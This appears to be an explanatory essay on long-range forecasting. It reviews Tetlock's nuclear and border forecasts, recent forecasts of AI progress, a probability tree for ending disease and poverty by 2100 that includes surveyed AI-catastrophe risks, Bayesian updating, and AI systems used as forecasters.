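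Some long-range forecasts were clear. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

Better evidence came four years later, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead from people who studied world politics, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power and, in 1997, also the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues scored the answers after the last of them came due in 2022.

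Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for each forecast is:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over all three time spans, specialists in nuclear weapons scored 0.034 on the nuclear questions, and everyone else scored 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As the time span lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

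A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. A forecaster's score is the chance that they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
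| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, everyone | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that whether something can be forecast depends on how regular its causes are. Specialists can list the materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, but borders change for many different local reasons.

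The evidence is thin, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Malaria deaths and extreme poverty are fairly similar to those subjects, because they usually change gradually and experts understand many of their causes. AGI is much less similar, because nobody has a reliable list of what it requires. Cotra's error about algorithms shows that even a careful forecaster can be far wrong about a familiar input.

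### How recent AI forecasts have done

Recent forecasts avoid several of the problems Muehlhauser described, because many state a number or a probability and have clear rules for judging how accurate they were. But they cover only a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by 2025. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

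By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

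Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 covers a group that expected much faster progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median was seven points too high on a coding test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the true figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the gap, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

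In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

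Todd also scored his own forecasts. As a member of LEAP's panel, he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when scores were multiplying. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, it will reach 8% a year later if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 16% if it keeps doubling.

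These results cover three different kinds of forecast:

| Kind | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | FrontierMath: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% chance (superforecasters) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Revenue | Three AI companies: $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
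| Whole economy | No large effect on GDP or employment by now | None by October 2026 |

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. But even the scenario in *AI 2027*, which was meant to be aggressive, was too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate.

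### The missed mathematics forecasts

The largest error concerned mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

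Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Someone whose median forecast was 2054 could still have given a 10% chance of a solution by 2027. Even Todd's 7% isn't a serious error on its own, because about one in 14 events with that probability should happen. It is more worrying that so many forecasts missed in the same direction. But the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, so a single false belief about how AI would handle it could explain all of those misses.

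Not all AI forecasts have underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey in 2023 and judged the researchers' forecasts about right overall. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were mostly too early. A general rule drawn from either result would have been wrong about 2026.

### Why the economy hasn't changed yet

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, although AI's capabilities and revenue grew faster than they expected. This may be because AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of an American economy worth roughly $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad, so doubling it would barely change the national figures.

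This success is therefore weak evidence of who will be right in the 2030s. If AI revenue tripled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $2.7 trillion in three years, or about 9% of today's US economy, but if it grew by 30% a year, it would reach only $220 billion. Both paths start from the same small number, so people who expected either one could have correctly predicted an ordinary 2026. In 2025, for example, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but also that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

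### How far to adjust forecasts for 2050 and 2100

Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve should move their dates earlier, but how much earlier depends on whether the faster progress lasts. Suppose that in April 2025 somebody expected AGI in April 2050, and that in the 18 months since, AI has made the progress this person expected to take three years. If progress now returns to the speed they assumed, AGI will arrive in October 2048, 18 months early. If progress stays twice as fast, the original 25-year wait will halve and AGI will arrive in October 2037.

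We can't tell from the last 18 months which of these is closer, because those months would look the same in both cases. They are also a small part of the period covered by a forecast for 2050, and an even smaller part for 2100. The forecast errors from those months largely share one cause, the faster trend that began in 2024, so twenty missed forecasts are much weaker evidence than twenty independent mistakes would be.

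Accuracy over a few years also does not identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and participants' views about the major risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than people who expected it later. The company leaders' small error would also matter much more over a longer period. If everything takes three times as long as expected, something forecast to take six months arrives a year late, and something forecast to take 25 years arrives fifty years late.

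Some forecasters have already partly corrected for their past errors. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. LEAP's experts made their AGI forecasts in April and May 2026, after much of the acceleration was visible but before the autumn's results in mathematics. Moving their dates earlier by the full size of the errors made in 2025 would count some of the same evidence twice.

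LEAP's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and it would be reasonable to raise that to about 50%. This adjustment is a judgement rather than a calculation, and someone who finds METR's evidence about faster AI research convincing could go higher. The 80% chance by 2100 should rise by a few points at most, because an error of ten or fifteen years matters much less over that period and recent progress is only weak evidence about whether some lasting obstacle lies ahead.

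The range of dates should also be wider than most people make it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow that at most half could be right, whatever the result. A forecaster who has just been surprised by fast progress should therefore give more probability to the 2030s but keep some on the 2080s.

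None of this justifies raising forecasts for technologies that depend on large amounts of new equipment. Forecasts for carbon capture and hydrogen were too high, and those technologies are a closer comparison for quantum computers or factories full of robots than a mathematics test is. Forecasts for health and poverty should become more optimistic only to the extent that an earlier AGI would improve those outcomes. There is no record yet of how well anyone predicts the effect of highly capable AI on either.

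## Combining the steps and updating the result

A probability tree puts all the steps of a forecast into one calculation. It splits the future into branches, gives each branch a probability that assumes the earlier branches have happened, and multiplies along each path. The sample claim first needs a version that somebody could check. This one covers its second half, using two of the thresholds suggested earlier:

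> In 2100, fewer than 1% of people will die of a disease before age 70, at that year's death rates, and fewer than 1% will live on less than $8.30 a day, at 2021 prices.

The rewritten claim doesn't mention superintelligence or quantum computers, because they are only possible ways of getting there.

### The branch that optimistic forecasts leave out

The sample claim leaves out the possibility that superintelligence does enough damage to prevent its benefits. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about harm on two very different scales.

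One was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it happened, there was a 50% chance it would be by 2035, which puts the experts' overall chance by then at about 31%. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A world that suffered such an event could still end disease and poverty, so these figures are too high to use in the tree.

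The other was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes that might kill nobody. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the range was still 0% to 70%. In the December 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as Portfolio reports.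 Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The question covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control, and the answers don't show how much of the 10% belongs to each, though people often quote these figures as the chance of extinction alone. The question also sets no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that even among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

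Some people inside the companies give higher figures. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. LEAP's median expert gave only a 5% chance, by 2050 and assuming rapid progress, of a catastrophe that most people might survive. Hubinger may know things that the panel doesn't, but this is one person's estimate.

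Optimistic forecasts also tend to leave out politics. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A dictatorship could still cure its citizens' diseases and make them richer, so the rewritten claim might come true in a world few optimists would want.

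### The tree

If ending disease and poverty takes about twenty years, AGI and ASI must both arrive by 2080 to help in the way the sample claim describes. "Severe harm" here means that, before 2100, either a catastrophe of the size LEAP asked about occurs or humans permanently lose control.

| Step | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2080 | 70% | Survey: LEAP's answers imply 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100 |
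| ASI by 2080, if AGI arrives by then | 70% | Assumed |
| Severe harm, if ASI arrives | 15% | Survey, adjusted: LEAP's 10% for rapid progress, plus an allowance for loss of control |
| Severe harm, if only AGI arrives | 5% | Assumed, between LEAP's slow and rapid figures |
| Severe harm, if neither arrives | 2% | Survey: LEAP's figure for slow progress |
| Wide deployment, if there is no severe harm | 85% | Assumed |
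| Both thresholds met in 2100 | 0–40%, depending on the branch | Assumed |

Even the survey figures don't fit perfectly, because LEAP's scenarios describe AI in 2030 and not in 2080. The steps combine into eight possible worlds:

| World | Calculation | Chance of this world | Chance of the benefit in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI, severe harm | 0.49 × 0.15 | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASI, no severe harm, wide deployment | 0.49 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 35.4% | 40% | 14.2% |
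| ASI, no severe harm, limited deployment | 0.49 × 0.85 × 0.15 | 6.2% | 10% | 0.6% |
| AGI only, severe harm | 0.21 × 0.05 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI only, no severe harm, wide deployment | 0.21 × 0.95 × 0.85 | 17.0% | 15% | 2.5% |
| AGI only, no severe harm, limited deployment | 0.21 × 0.95 × 0.15 | 3.0% | 5% | 0.1% |
| No AGI by 2080, severe harm | 0.30 × 0.02 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| No AGI by 2080, no severe harm | 0.30 × 0.98 | 29.4% | 5% | 1.5% |

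Adding up the last column gives about a 19% chance that the rewritten claim comes true. Severe harm, which the sample claim doesn't mention, has about a 9% chance.

More than a fifth of the 19% comes from worlds without ASI by 2080. That share would be larger for an easier goal. Someone living on $2 a day would reach the poverty threshold with income growth of only 1.9% a year, and incomes have often grown faster than that without AGI.

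The 19% chance of the benefit doesn't depend on quantum or biological computers. The original claim requires one of them to run the leading AI system by 2100, and the chance of that was about 5%. Worlds with ASI contribute 14.8 percentage points of the 19%, and 5% of that is about 0.7%. That figure might double if a superintelligence were good at inventing new hardware, but it would still be far below 19%. The original claim also requires its prediction for 2050 to come true.

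### The two inputs that matter most

Over the ranges that seem plausible, the result depends most on the chance of the benefit in a world with widely deployed ASI and on the chance of AGI by 2080. Here is the total when only those two change:

| Chance of the benefit with widely deployed ASI | AGI by 2080: 50% | AGI by 2080: 70% | AGI by 2080: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 40% | 15% | 19% | 23% |
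| 70% | 23% | 30% | 37% |

With the other input held at its central value, varying the chance of the benefit moves the total by 20 percentage points, while varying the chance of AGI moves it by eight. Several surveys cover AGI, but none described here covers how likely widely deployed superintelligence would be to end disease and poverty. The input with the largest effect on the total is therefore a guess, and a better survey of AGI dates wouldn't improve it.

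### Common errors

*Treating dependent steps as independent* can make a forecast too low. The 40% for the benefit is the chance that both disease and poverty end in a world with widely deployed ASI. Suppose each has a 50% chance of ending in such a world. Multiplying gives 25%, but the two outcomes share causes, such as economic growth and governments that spend money on the poor. If disease would end in 80% of the worlds where poverty does, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Using 25% would lower the tree's total from 19% to 14%.

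Ignoring dependence can also make an event look too likely. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes additional precautions. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

LEAP's answers imply only about a 16% chance of its smaller harm event by 2031. The definitions differ, since the MIT experts could also count intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. But a single disaster could fall under several of the 18 risks, so it is wrong to combine them this way.

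A forecaster who counts only the path through widely deployed ASI, and leaves out other routes to the goal, gets 14% and misses a quarter of the goal's total probability. This error is common in sceptical articles, which list everything that has to go right for one route and then treat the goal as unreachable if that route fails.

People can mistake a more detailed claim for a more likely one. "Superintelligent quantum computers will end disease and poverty by 2100" can sound more believable than "Disease and poverty will end by 2100" because it explains how. But the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is, so the longer one can't be more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

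### Updating before the date arrives

Nobody has to wait until 2100 to learn something about the forecast. Imagine two forecasters who both think AGI has the same chance of arriving in any given year. One expects a median wait of 5 years and the other expects 25. Each view implies a probability of still having no AGI after *t* years:

P(no AGI after t years) = 0.5^(t ÷ median wait)

After ten years this is 0.5², or 25%, for the faster view and 0.5^0.4, or 76%, for the slower one. Ten years without AGI are therefore about three times as likely if the slower view is right. Bayes' rule turns this into an update:

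new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on one view ÷ chance of it on the other)

| Years without AGI | Chance on the faster view | Chance on the slower view | Shift towards the slower view | Probability of the slower view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 1.2 to 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 50% | 87% | 1.7 to 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 25% | 76% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 6% | 57% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

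The result also depends on the initial probability. Someone who started out 80% sure of the faster view would still give it a 57% probability after ten years without AGI. If AGI instead arrived in the first year, the odds on the faster view would rise almost fivefold.

Assuming the same chance of AGI every year keeps the arithmetic simple, but few forecasters believe the chance is constant. If someone expected AGI mainly in years eight to twelve, five years without it would give little reason to doubt the forecast. Forecasters should therefore write down their probability for each year, or at least for several dates, at the start.

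The tree's total changes as its steps happen or fail to happen. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the first input would become 100% and the total would rise from 19% to 25%. If ASI followed, the total would rise to 30%. Both figures are probably too low, because such early arrivals would leave far more than twenty years to end disease and poverty, which should also raise the assumed chances of the benefit.

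### Scoring the checkpoints

The Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Take the earlier forecast of a 70% chance that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill fewer than 250,000 people in 2050. Lower scores are better:

- If it comes true, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming 100% to sound confident would raise the expected score to 0.30.

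One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a long-range forecast needs dozens of checkpoints. The Brier score also works poorly for forecasts of rare disasters. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, forecasts of 0.08% and 1% both score almost zero, even though the second is more than twelve times the first.

### Choosing indicators for each link

A good indicator would probably look different if the forecast were off course than if it were on course. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a forecaster should set them in advance.

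| Link | Indicator | Reading that would raise the estimate | Reading that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Remote Labor Index, the share of real freelance projects that AI completes at least as well as a professional | Above 90% by 2030 | Stuck below 60% for five years |
| ASI | Time taken to double the efficiency of AI software with a fixed supply of chips | Each doubling is faster than the last | Doublings slow down even after AI does most of the research |
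| No severe harm | AI-driven events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion | None by 2040, despite heavy use of AI | Several by 2031 |
| Wide deployment | Productivity growth in rich and poor countries | Above 4% a year for five years | Still about 2% ten years after AGI |
| Less disease | Life expectancy worldwide | Up more than four years in a decade | Up less than two years in a decade |
| Less poverty | Income growth among the world's poorest tenth | Above 4% a year for ten years | Below 1.9% a year for ten years |
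| Quantum hardware | Logical qubits that can run long calculations | 200 by 2029, plus an algorithm that greatly speeds up general learning | Fewer than 200 in 2035 |

Quantum hardware matters only for the claim as originally worded. Even a million logical qubits would barely change the 19% unless they helped to cure diseases or raise incomes.

The harm indicator is the hardest to interpret. Several disasters would suggest that AI is more dangerous than the tree assumes, but some of LEAP's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a much larger catastrophe could happen.

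The size of the update depends on how much more likely the reading is in one kind of world than in the other. Suppose that by 2050 the chance of dying of a disease before 70 has halved worldwide, and that a forecaster considers this three times as likely in worlds that will meet both thresholds in 2100 as in worlds that will not. If ASI is widely deployed, the tree gives the benefit a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by three gives 2 to 1, or 67%, and with everything else fixed the tree's total rises from 19% to 28%.

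Several indicators may also respond to the same event. If one new model raises scores on freelance projects, coding and office work in the same month, the gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Asking AI systems for the forecast

AI systems can now do much of this work. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system built by FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Some philanthropists had just started a project to end such infections. The system used 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted an ambiguity in the question.

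FutureSearch's system explained its 7% with a list of requirements that all had to succeed. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable was tight, people might not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and the US has no routine count of colds. The list is useful, but it contains two of the errors above. Vaccines, sprays and cleaner air are partly alternatives, so not all of them have to work. And the explanation calls the goal very hard "without transformative AI acceleration", which leaves it unclear whether the 7% includes that route. Suppose it doesn't, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving early enough, and that colds would then have a 40% chance of halving:

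0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 40% = 10.3%

The missing count of colds might prevent anyone from finding out whether colds had halved, but it wouldn't prevent them from halving.

Three similar forecasts are reassuring only if the forecasters reached them independently, and they may have relied on the same evidence. Kauk put AI Impacts' question about extinction and disempowerment to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. They were probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 independent forecasts.

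The evidence for AI forecasters is much better on short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

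Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters rarely updated their predictions and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the correlation between its forecasts and those prices was 0.994. The institute itself says its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

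None of these tests covers forecasts that reach anywhere near 2100. The Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 had 297 scored questions, all about events between January and May. A similar test of 25-year forecasts would take 25 years to finish. So far, people's accuracy on short-range questions has been almost no help in deciding whose views on the century's largest risks to trust, and there is no evidence yet that AI systems are different.

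The reason AI systems forecast well may also not carry over to steps without precedent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks their main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen and reports that bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August. A forecast about colds can draw on decades of failed vaccines, but reading faster doesn't help a system find past cases of superintelligence ending poverty, because there are none.

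AI forecasters are more useful for updating a tree. The tree above has eleven inputs, and checking them all monthly at $8 each would cost about $1,000 a year. A person would still have to decide whether a changed answer came from real news or just from variation between runs of the model.
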